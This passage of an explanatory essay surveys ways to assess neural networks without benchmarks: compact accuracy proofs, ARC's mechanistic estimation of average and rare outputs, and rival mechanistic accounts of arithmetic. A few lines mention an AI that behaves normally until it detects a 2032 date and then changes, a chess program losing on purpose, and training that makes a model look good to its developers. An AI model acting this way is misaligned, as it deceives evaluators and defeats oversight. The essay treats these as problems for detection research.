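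The proof has some advantages over a sample. Its guarantee is certain, while a sample can mislead by chance. The proof also bounds the model's performance on each group of inputs separately, so an evaluator can reweight the groups to get a guarantee for a different mix of inputs, though that guarantee may be weaker. In the interview, Filan suggests that proofs are most valuable when a model might behave very badly on a few inputs that are hard to find. This is a good reason to want a proof, but the proof has to be almost perfectly tight on those inputs, because one that leaves 790,000 sequences uncertified can't rule out a rare failure among them.

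### Grading an explanation

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and turned into a way of measuring how good an explanation is. Researchers often judge explanations by whether they seem plausible, or by ablations that depend on the choice of examples. A proof can be measured by its length and the accuracy it certifies, and a researcher can't improve either by describing the mechanism more persuasively. Gross also sees this measure as a suitable target for AI systems that generate explanations automatically, since it would be hard to game.

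One way to measure how much a proof relies on understanding is to count the numbers it has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force treats the model as a table of 2^30 (about a billion) numbers, one score for each possible answer to each sequence. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 numbers unexplained, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. These counts are far smaller than the full table, but the network itself has only about 8,300 weights.

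To test whether more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees, the researchers used the natural variation among their 151 models. In each model, the dominant pattern in the attention scores is that larger numbers score higher. This pattern is on average 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies between models. The higher the ratio, the more accurately this pattern alone explains the scores. Proofs that rely on this explanation and treat everything else as worst-case error tended to give tighter guarantees for models with a higher ratio, when proofs of the same length were compared.

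The effect is modest. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. Increasing the ratio by one standard deviation (130) raises the guarantee by about 2.6% of the model's true accuracy. For models with longer sequences, the ratio accounts for between 22% and 42% of the variation. These results support using proofs to grade explanations, but they come from one kind of explanation on one task.

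The comparison also works only between proofs of similar length. Across all 102 proofs, the ones that use more understanding of the model give weaker guarantees, because they also compress it more and so lose detail. A weak guarantee could therefore mean that the model is inaccurate, the explanation is wrong, or the proof is very short.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) assesses four interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, against criteria from the philosophy of science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the proofs take many of these criteria into account. Jaburi had already worked on such proofs, so the endorsement isn't entirely independent.

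### How small errors compound

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, or tables of numbers. Each matrix has a few strong patterns that the researchers can explain, plus a small remainder that looks like random noise. Multiplying the matrices also multiplies these remainders.

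In the model the researchers studied most closely, this noise changes the gap between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Each step up from one number to the next adds about 7 to the score, so the noise hardly matters. But they only know this from multiplying the matrices together, one of the calculations a shorter proof has to avoid. If they measure the matrices separately and assume the remainders combine in the worst possible way, the limit on the error rises to 97. The proof then can't rule out that the model pays more attention to 37 than to 50, and the accuracy it certifies falls from 63.5% to 29.3%. A cruder standard method puts the limit at 2,732, more than six times the difference in score between 0 and 63.

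In practice the errors mostly cancel out. A proof has to show why they cancel, and if the remainders are noise, there may be no short explanation. Gross and colleagues speculate that this is often the case.

The problem is likely to be much worse in large models, because worst-case errors can multiply from layer to layer. If the worst-case assumption overstates the error by a factor of two at each layer, the limit on the error is twice as high as it should be with one layer and about a billion times too high with 30. The proof might then fail to guarantee any accuracy, even if the model is very accurate and researchers have a good explanation of every layer.

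Gross told Filan that two kinds of noise might need different solutions. Some noise does nothing useful, and researchers could try to remove it by training the model a little further. The rest comes from components that do important work on other inputs, so removing it would damage the model. Researchers might instead have to rearrange the network so that its parts interfere with each other more predictably. Gross had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. The paper also suggests giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what typically happens. ARC, which funded the project, is pursuing such average-case estimates.

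### Attempts on larger networks

Unlike most language models, the models in the 2024 paper have no MLP layers. These layers are harder to compress because they put a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, between two matrix multiplications. Without that step, a researcher could replace the two matrices with a single one.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies an MLP layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. The model adds two numbers on a clock face with 59 hours and, like the network described earlier, represents numbers as waves. The MLP layer doubles the frequency of these waves. Yip and colleagues found that it does this much as a student estimates the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles, with each neuron supplying one rectangle.

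This explanation makes it possible to limit the layer's error with little computation. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the curve can't move far from the top of a narrow rectangle. Adding up the largest possible deviations takes one step per neuron, without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. For the four wave frequencies in the main model, the resulting upper limits range from 48% to 70% of the correct value, while the actual errors are only 3% to 5%. The limits are loose because they are calculated as if the curve were as steep as possible everywhere and errors never cancelled. They apply to the MLP layer's calculation, and Yip and colleagues don't turn them into a guarantee about the whole model's accuracy.

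Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, proved accuracy guarantees for networks with a ReLU step. Their main networks have one hidden layer and learn to work out the result of doing one rearrangement of five objects after another. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 possible questions. The proof runs three times faster than brute force and certifies an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The others may be just as accurate but have weaker guarantees because the explanation fits them less well. Wu and colleagues also used the proofs to compare rival explanations of these networks.

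Researchers have also started to apply the idea to small language models. Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but covers many layers at once. Researchers would train a crosscoder on any model and use its features as the explanation. The paper's main experiments use a version of TinyStories-33M, the story-writing network that Habibi and colleagues also started from.

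The proof first calculates how well the model would do if the crosscoder described it perfectly, then limits the difference between the description and the real model. It works through the layers in order, using the rule

error after this layer ≤ *K* × error before this layer + new error,

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. The new error arises partly because several features can act on the same neuron, and a nonlinear neuron's response to two features together isn't the sum of its responses to each. To save work, the proof considers only the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the others as error.

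In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total input to a neuron, so this assumption is poor. The researchers changed the crosscoder's training to discourage overlap between features. This raised the share to 60% with almost no added error in reconstructing the model's activations, and to 80% with about 20% more error. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved about 60% of an MLP layer's performance, up from 10%. The trade-off between overlap and reconstruction error looked similar in a TinyStories model with 124 million weights and in Pythia language models spanning three orders of magnitude in size.

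Even so, the method gives a meaningful limit only within a single MLP layer. For the whole model, the errors are too large for the proof to certify anything, and the researchers have not fully worked out how to treat attention layers. They present their measure of how features interact, rather than the proof, as their main result.

The length of a proof also leaves out the work of finding it, because researchers count only the time it takes to check the proof. In the interview with Filan, Gross explains that building a proof from a crosscoder means running the model on every item in the dataset and recording its activations. Anyone who does that could also record the model's answers and score them. Gross mentions that sampling could reduce the computation this step requires, but the guarantee would then be probabilistic, as it is with an ordinary benchmark.

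For larger models, a probabilistic guarantee about the mechanism may be more realistic. *Same behavior, different mechanism* uses a limited number of interventions to certify claims about six language models, with a 5% risk of error. One such claim is that a few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) are enough for a particular task. These certificates cover much larger networks than any of the accuracy proofs, but they describe the size of a circuit. The researchers still measured the models' accuracy by running them on 4,096 prompts.

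## Estimating average performance without test inputs

ARC's plan to deduce a model's average score from its structure would be the most literal replacement for benchmarks, because it would produce the same number without test inputs. Unlike the accuracy proofs, ARC's estimates only have to be close on average, so they can benefit from errors that cancel out.

### One neuron and three conditions

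The simplest case is a single ReLU unit, which sets negative inputs to zero. Suppose the input *x* is standard normal, meaning that it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is then

∫₀^∞ *x* · e^(−*x*²/2) / √(2π) d*x* = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Someone who didn't know this formula could estimate the average output by running the unit on random inputs. The output has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, so the standard error after *N* runs is √(0.341/*N*). Reducing the standard error to 0.001 takes about 341,000 runs.

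The savings can be much larger for rare events. In an example from ARC, a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. The conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. An evaluator would need about 10^18 random runs to see one. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with roughly 3 million runs in total, and multiply them. That many runs would produce only about one hit per condition, so a reliable estimate might take a hundred times more, which is still a tiny fraction of 10^18.

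The calculation is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If a single cause triggers all three, catastrophes could happen once in a million runs, a trillion times more often than estimated. A useful method therefore needs a way to find which parts of a network are correlated.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let *M* be a model combined with a scoring rule, so that its output is a score, and let θ be its weights. ARC conjectures that every type of network has a suitable estimator *G*, which is an algorithm for estimating the average score. For any weights θ, there is also an explanation π, no longer than roughly the weights themselves, that *G* can use as advice. For every error tolerance ε, *G* must meet three conditions:

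- Running time: *G* takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the model 1/ε² times.
- Error: the squared error of *G* is at most ε² times the variance of the score. This is the error an evaluator would expect from averaging 1/ε² random runs.
- Method: *G* is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the average from the network's structure.

For example, if a model gets 90% of questions right, the variance of its score on one question is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With ε = 0.01, the estimator gets about as much computing time as 10,000 runs of the model, and its typical error can be at most 0.3 percentage points.

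ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that a model's unchecked behavior resembles its checked behavior. Suppose a model has 2^20 possible inputs (about a million), the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the model outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Ordinary sampling would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must estimate 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, unless the explanation gives a reason for the pattern.

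The rule also applies to a network's parts. An ARC researcher wrote in mid-2026 that a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples does not justify assuming they are correlated in general. This standard would exclude most conclusions from ablation and activation patching, because they generalize from a set of prompts. It would also exclude the shortcut in the three-condition example, which still samples each condition.

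ARC supports the principle by arguing that any pattern sampling can detect must either have a structural cause or be small enough to check directly. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a rough analysis suggests 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If only 10 of the bits affect the output, the explanation can list them, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. If the difference instead arises because several parts of the circuit reuse the same bits, the explanation can describe the resulting correlations.

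This first version of the principle has a loophole. Someone could write the model's average score into the explanation, and the estimator could copy it. The estimator would then be fast and exactly right, even though the explanation contained no information about how the model works.

ARC closes the loophole by splitting the input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*. The explanation has to be ready before anyone draws *c* at random, and the estimator must then find the average over *x* for that particular *c*. The error condition becomes

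E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(*M*(*c*, *x*))],

where E_c and E_x are averages over *c* and *x*, and Var_x is the variance over *x*. In a reading test, for example, *c* might be a passage and *x* a question about it. If *c* is 100 bits long, there are 2^100 different averages, far too many to list in an explanation the size of the weights.

### Carrying the calculation through the layers

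*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to networks made only of MLP layers, with ReLU activations, random weights and standard normal inputs. The first layer is easy because each neuron receives a normally distributed input, as in the one-neuron example. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so the second layer's inputs are no longer normally distributed.

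The researchers' method, cumulant propagation, works with a summary of all possible activations at a layer instead of with particular inputs. The summary consists of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, and are zero for a normal distribution. The algorithm chooses a maximum order *K* and updates the summary layer by layer:

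1. It applies the weight matrix *W*. A new mean is a weighted sum of the old ones, and a covariance matrix Σ becomes *W*Σ*W*ᵀ. Higher-order cumulants follow a similar rule.
2. It approximates ReLU by a polynomial that fits best where the neuron's inputs are most likely to fall. This gives formulas for the cumulants after ReLU in terms of those before it.
3. It drops most of the terms above order *K* and moves on to the next layer. At the end, it outputs the means.

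A small invented example shows why higher-order cumulants matter. Two ReLU units receive independent standard normal inputs, and a third unit subtracts one output from the other and applies ReLU again. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If we treat it as normal, the third unit's average output is √(0.682/(2π)), or about 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The difference isn't normal, since both units output zero a quarter of the time. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms instead of two, so the sum is much closer to normal and a few orders of cumulants can be enough.

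For networks with *n* neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², which is *n* times longer. The theorem applies when the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows, the error is averaged over random weights, and the target ε² is of order 1/*n*² or smaller. It also requires a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU, though the researchers expect the result to extend to it. These running times omit constant factors, so the speedup at width 256 is not necessarily 256-fold.

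The researchers therefore also tested ReLU networks of that width. With four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm were around 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling, and in some cases more. They outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold, but with eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4.

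These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because it has not seriously tried to optimize them for hardware. To measure the estimates' accuracy, the researchers also had to run the networks on about 17 billion random inputs. That is acceptable when developing a method, but an evaluator who had to do it for every new model would gain nothing from the method.

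### Estimating rare outputs

ARC calls the problem of estimating the probability of rare events low-probability estimation. Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm on it by replacing the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower (about 1 in 570,000). It beat every alternative the researchers tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

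Results on trained language models are less encouraging. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million weights. Each method estimated the probability that the model would rank a randomly chosen word, such as "tree", as the most likely next word. This probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method was limited to about 100,000 runs.

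The best method based on internals split each of the model's final activations into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned *n* samples into *n*² synthetic ones. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to trigger the event and reweights the results to correct for this. Plain sampling is therefore too weak a baseline for rare events. A mechanistic estimate would have to beat a targeted search for failures to replace behavioral testing for such events.

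In Hilton's example, such a search might fail because a model behaves normally until it detects strong evidence in its input that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. To trigger the change, testers would have to forge documents that a highly capable model would not detect as fake. With access to the internals, they might instead find the neurons that detect the date and see what would happen if all of them fired, even without knowing which documents would activate them.

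### Deeper networks

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, offered prizes for better ways to estimate the average outputs of random networks. Contestants could use any method within a fixed computing limit. The organizers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

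In the first phase, by contrast, the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The networks in that phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the public write-ups, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. Small errors in the estimated means accumulated from layer to layer. Tracking only means and variances gave about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling.

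One successful entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), ran every network on the same carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. This approach uses the general mathematics of ReLU networks but doesn't require an explanation of any particular network. The contestants at the top of the public leaderboard published nothing, and their errors were roughly a hundred times smaller than the best published errors, so the survey can't establish which technique works best.

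For the second phase, AIcrowd switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined 75% covariance propagation with 25% sampling in its final estimate and did better than either method alone. The two methods make different kinds of errors, so combining them may be more practical than choosing between them.

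### Trained networks

A network with random weights has no capabilities to measure. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each step of training is an inductive step. The inductive step is much harder. Cumulant propagation assumes that activations are close to normal and tracks the simplest departures from normality. Training can make particular higher-order departures important, and the current algorithm would drop them.

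ARC tests its ideas about trained networks on very small ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. For ARC, explaining one of these models means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, or of the loss that it was trained to minimize. The researchers have spent the longest on models that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest:

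| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Nearly exact, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

The smallest model's error rate can be estimated accurately without test inputs. Its choice between the two numbers *x* and *y* depends on whether *ax* − *by* is positive, where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that differ from one region of inputs to another. The model would be perfect if its answer changed exactly at *x* = *y*. In the regions around that line, *a* and *b* agree to about one part in 2^11, so the model switches its answer slightly too early or too late. The errors fall in two thin slivers that contain 1 in 2π × 2^11 inputs, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured error rate, and confirming it by sampling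 would take tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also uses "surprise accounting" to check whether an explanation is complete. This method adds up, in bits, the coincidences the explanation relies on and whatever remains surprising about the model's accuracy given the explanation. For the smallest model, the total is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from *a* and *b* being almost equal in two regions. ARC considers a model fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting its weights, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

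In the 432-weight model, the researchers worked out what several neurons do. One approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used these ideas to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate, but they couldn't turn their partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained model's accuracy. An evaluator could learn that accuracy to within about two percentage points by running the model on 500 random lists. ARC says that matching this kind of sampling on the 432-weight model would be a major research breakthrough.

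In *Returning to ARC* and the discussion below it, Paul Christiano (2026), ARC's executive director, says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks by its own standard. One commenter replied that a new tool had calculated the 432-weight model's accuracy from its weights and got 95.3019%, the same figure as sampling. But the code is private, and an estimate for one model can be close by chance. ARC's challenge is to match sampling's average accuracy over many slightly altered copies of the model, using the same amount of computation. The commenter's summary doesn't report that comparison.

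ARC doesn't expect that an explanation can always be found from the finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were this hard to interpret, analyzing them would be no more useful in practice than running the network. ARC therefore wants a second algorithm to build the explanation while the model trains, recording each structure as it forms and using about as much compute as training does. If this is the only way to get an explanation, an outside evaluator will need the developer's cooperation during training as well as a copy of the weights.

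ARC has got furthest with this on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the last set of weights is trained. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on this case but no full solution. The ARC researcher who described the plan in mid-2026 says there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure would be a huge red flag. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. For now, the only way to find out how many of a set of random math problems GPT-5.6 will solve is to run it on them.

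### What an evaluator would get

A mechanistic estimate also requires a mathematical description of the inputs, and no formula describes the requests people send to a chatbot. ARC would learn the distribution of these requests from real examples and analyze only the model mechanistically. ARC reasons that training may have shaped the model, unlike the world's data, to look good to its developers. A replacement for a programming benchmark would therefore still start with a collection of programming tasks, though perhaps a smaller one.

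The scoring rule has to be mathematical too. Chess meets this requirement, and Wu and colleagues point out that ARC's conjecture implies it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. An essay-writing benchmark with human judges doesn't meet it unless someone can replace the judges with a formal rule or another model.

ARC expects explanations to be in a formal language and possibly as long and incomprehensible as the network's weights, so a person might not be able to read even a successful one. Only the estimator has to be able to use them. When a commenter asked what this would mean for a chess program, Christiano replied that an explanation should make it possible to predict win rates from a given position with less computation than playing games, and to find some of the positions where the program fails. It would not help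 anyone teach a person the rules of chess. If the program sometimes lost on purpose, the estimated chance of winning would drop in those situations, but the output would not identify the reason.

Another commenter objected that a model's internals alone can't determine whether it is doing what people want, because that also depends on the people and the situation. This objection matters less for capabilities, where a benchmark's scoring rule already defines success. Asked separately how ARC's method would preserve the intended meaning of a goal, Christiano said ARC is currently working on phenomena with precise definitions. He conceded that his ideas for properties with no good definition are far from complete.

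Checking the estimates may be a bigger problem for evaluators. They can check an estimate of 90% accuracy with a few hundred test runs, but no feasible number of runs could confirm a probability of 10^−18. ARC also doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation, and hopes instead to prove that the whole procedure is accurate on average over the randomness in training. Evaluators would then have to rely on that proof and on the developer having run the procedure correctly.

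## Competing explanations of how networks do arithmetic

For mechanistic explanations to count as evidence, researchers who study the same kind of network should arrive at the same explanation. Arithmetic is a good test of this because the right answers are always known and several teams have studied nearly identical networks. These teams have mostly agreed about what individual parts of a network respond to but have often disagreed about what method the parts carry out together.

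### Adding with cosines

Nearly all of this work builds on *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studies a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. For example, 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113, or 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, adding 1 to a number moves it *k*/113 of the way around. The network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add *a* and *b*, it gives every possible answer *c* a score of approximately

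Σ α_k · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where the sum runs over the five frequencies and α_k is the weight on each. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 50 + 80 and *c* = 17, *a* + *b* − *c* is exactly 113, so all five cosines equal 1. With equal weights, the scores for 17 and two wrong answers are:

| Possible answer | Cosine at frequency 14 | Total of all five cosines |
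|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

The frequency-14 circle alone barely separates 17 from 25, because eight steps around it come to 112/113 of a full turn. The other four circles distinguish the two numbers.

To get these cosines, the network has to combine two numbers that it reads separately. It can do so with a school identity, where *w* stands for 2π*k*/113:

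cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

The cosine formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, and removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a very different kind of network, one that produces its answers as images.

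### The method forms before the score rises

The network memorizes its training sums early but gets most other sums wrong for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen sums climbs to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to build two "progress measures" that track what happens before the jump. For the first, they kept only the part of the output that the cosine method accounts for and measured the error that remained. For the second, they removed the five frequencies and measured the error on the training sums, which shows how far the network still gets by on memory. The two measures divide training into three phases:

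- **Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400).** The network learns the training sums by rote and doesn't use the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** The cosine method takes shape, and the network comes to depend on it even for sums it had memorized. The error on unseen sums stays flat.
- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** The network sheds its memorized answers, and only now does the error on unseen sums suddenly drop.

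Cleanup happens because training penalizes large weights, and the cosine method needs smaller weights than memorization does. Without this penalty or something like it, the networks never went from memorizing to generalizing.

Around epoch 9,000, the network would score poorly on a benchmark of unseen sums, although internal measures show that the method for solving them is largely in place. The poor score would accurately reflect its capability at that point, since it can't yet solve such sums reliably. The internal measures are better evidence of what it will be able to do after more training.

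The two measures would be hard to use as an early warning, though, because Nanda and colleagues could only calculate them after fully training the network and finding out which frequencies it uses. They also say they can't predict when the jump will come. Both measures still require running the network on sums and scoring edited versions of its output, so they don't eliminate testing.

### Clock and pizza

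Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different method. They used numbers that wrap around at 59. They called the original method the Clock, because it adds two angles, and the new one the Pizza.

Both methods start by placing numbers on circles. The Pizza then takes the midpoint between the two numbers being added, which usually lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock. So do 8 and 8, whose midpoint is at 8, directly opposite 2. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network only has to work out which line it is.

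The weakness of this method is pairs that sit directly opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the exact center, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the Pizza's scores has an extra factor that captures this,

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which shrinks toward zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues found the Clock in a standard transformer and the Pizza in one whose attention layer was fixed to treat all inputs alike. The Clock must multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily produce. One of several tests that distinguish them measures whether small changes to either number affect a score in the same way, as they should in the Pizza because it works from an average. The similarity between the two effects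 was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

The methods also fail in different ways. When the researchers left the Pizza network with only one circle, its overall accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero for number pairs a certain distance apart. With three circles, overall accuracy rose to 91.4%. The Clock network was 100% accurate with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers. A network can therefore compensate for the Pizza method's failures at certain distances by running several copies of the method with different spacings.

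After the researchers isolated a circle in that network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. Someone who knew only about the Clock could easily have taken 75% as decent support for it and missed the Pizza.

Whether these are two methods or one depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. Similarly, each circle narrows down the possible answers, and only one fits them all. This description explains why the networks get sums right, but predicting which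 sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed account.

### Two accounts of the same shuffling networks

The next disagreement was about how networks combine rearrangements of five objects. Two teams studied this kind of network and described different algorithms. Wu and colleagues later proved accuracy guarantees for such networks.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalized the Clock in *A Toy Model of Universality*. In their account, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix instead of a rotation. It multiplies two of these matrices to get the matrix for the combined rearrangement, then compares the result with every possible answer. Chan and Nanda had both worked on the original addition study, so it isn't surprising that they looked for something similar here.

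*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) proposes that the network works by elimination. One neuron might correspond to the set of rearrangements that move the second object to fourth place. If the correct answer is in this set, the neuron's inputs cancel out and it doesn't fire. Otherwise, it can fire and raise the score of every answer outside the set. Together, enough such neurons rule out every answer except the correct one.

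Wu and colleagues re-examined both accounts and found that each team had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how they work together. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step, where the multiplication is supposed to happen, as a black box. The elimination account was also incomplete, because it fits many choices of weights, including some that would make a network perform badly.

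Both teams had missed that the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of points. In the main example, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. Once all the pairs are added up, the score of a possible answer depends only on how it differs from the correct one. A network that followed this scheme exactly would be equally confident on all 14,400 questions, so a proof could cover all of them by checking one.

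This also explained why Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another, even though both would work for this task. The smallest set of points for the more common family has five points and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the other has ten points and needs 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues turned the elimination account and their own into proofs of a network's minimum accuracy, and ran both on 100 trained networks. The elimination account gave a guaranteed minimum of 0% for every network. Their own gave an average of 50.4%, with guarantees close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for about half. They found that many of the networks with failed guarantees departed from the explanation, for example because neurons for some pairs were missing. Among the 55 networks with no such departure, the average guarantee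 was 91.7%.

This is good evidence for the new account where it succeeds, but a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the elimination account, which may still be partly correct. Wu and colleagues wrote the proof for the elimination account themselves, and they acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary.

Interventions had not settled the question either. Stander and colleagues altered their networks in several ways and got results consistent with elimination. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that they knew could not work by elimination, and got similar results. An intervention can provide strong evidence against an explanation that fails the test, but passing is weak evidence for the explanation if a network that works differently would produce the same result.

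### Three accounts of addition in language models

Unlike the small networks, which learned a single task from scratch, language models learn addition from ordinary text. There are at least three accounts of how they add.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe how language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models, including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion weights. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, are enough to reproduce most of a model's arithmetic performance. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern. For example, one fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of 158, and other neurons raise that score further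 in response to other patterns, such as whether the first number is even.

They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types, then switched off one type at a time. On problems that matched the switched-off type's pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because several other types support the same answer. In Pythia, these neurons appeared gradually during training and were the main source of correct answers at every stage the researchers examined, so they found no sign that one method replaced another.

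Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead found something close to the Clock. Tegmark had also worked on the Clock and Pizza study. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99, and found that nine quantities capture most of what matters for addition: the number itself, and two coordinates on each of four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number itself traces a line, and a line combined with a circle makes a helix. For 36 + 59, turning the circle of 10 by six steps and then nine gives an answer ending in 5, and turning the circle of 100 by 36 steps and then 59 gives an answer around 95.

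To test this, they used activation patching on GPT-J, pasting in their nine-number description of an activation instead of the activation itself. This raised the score of the answer they were trying to restore by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. The effect disappeared when they scrambled the order of the numbers before fitting the helix, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

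GPT-J represents each of the two numbers, and later their sum, as a helix, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that computes the sum's helix from the other two. They suspect this step uses the same identity as the small networks. A helix also fits the sum less well in Llama than in GPT-J, and they think Llama likely uses a modified method.

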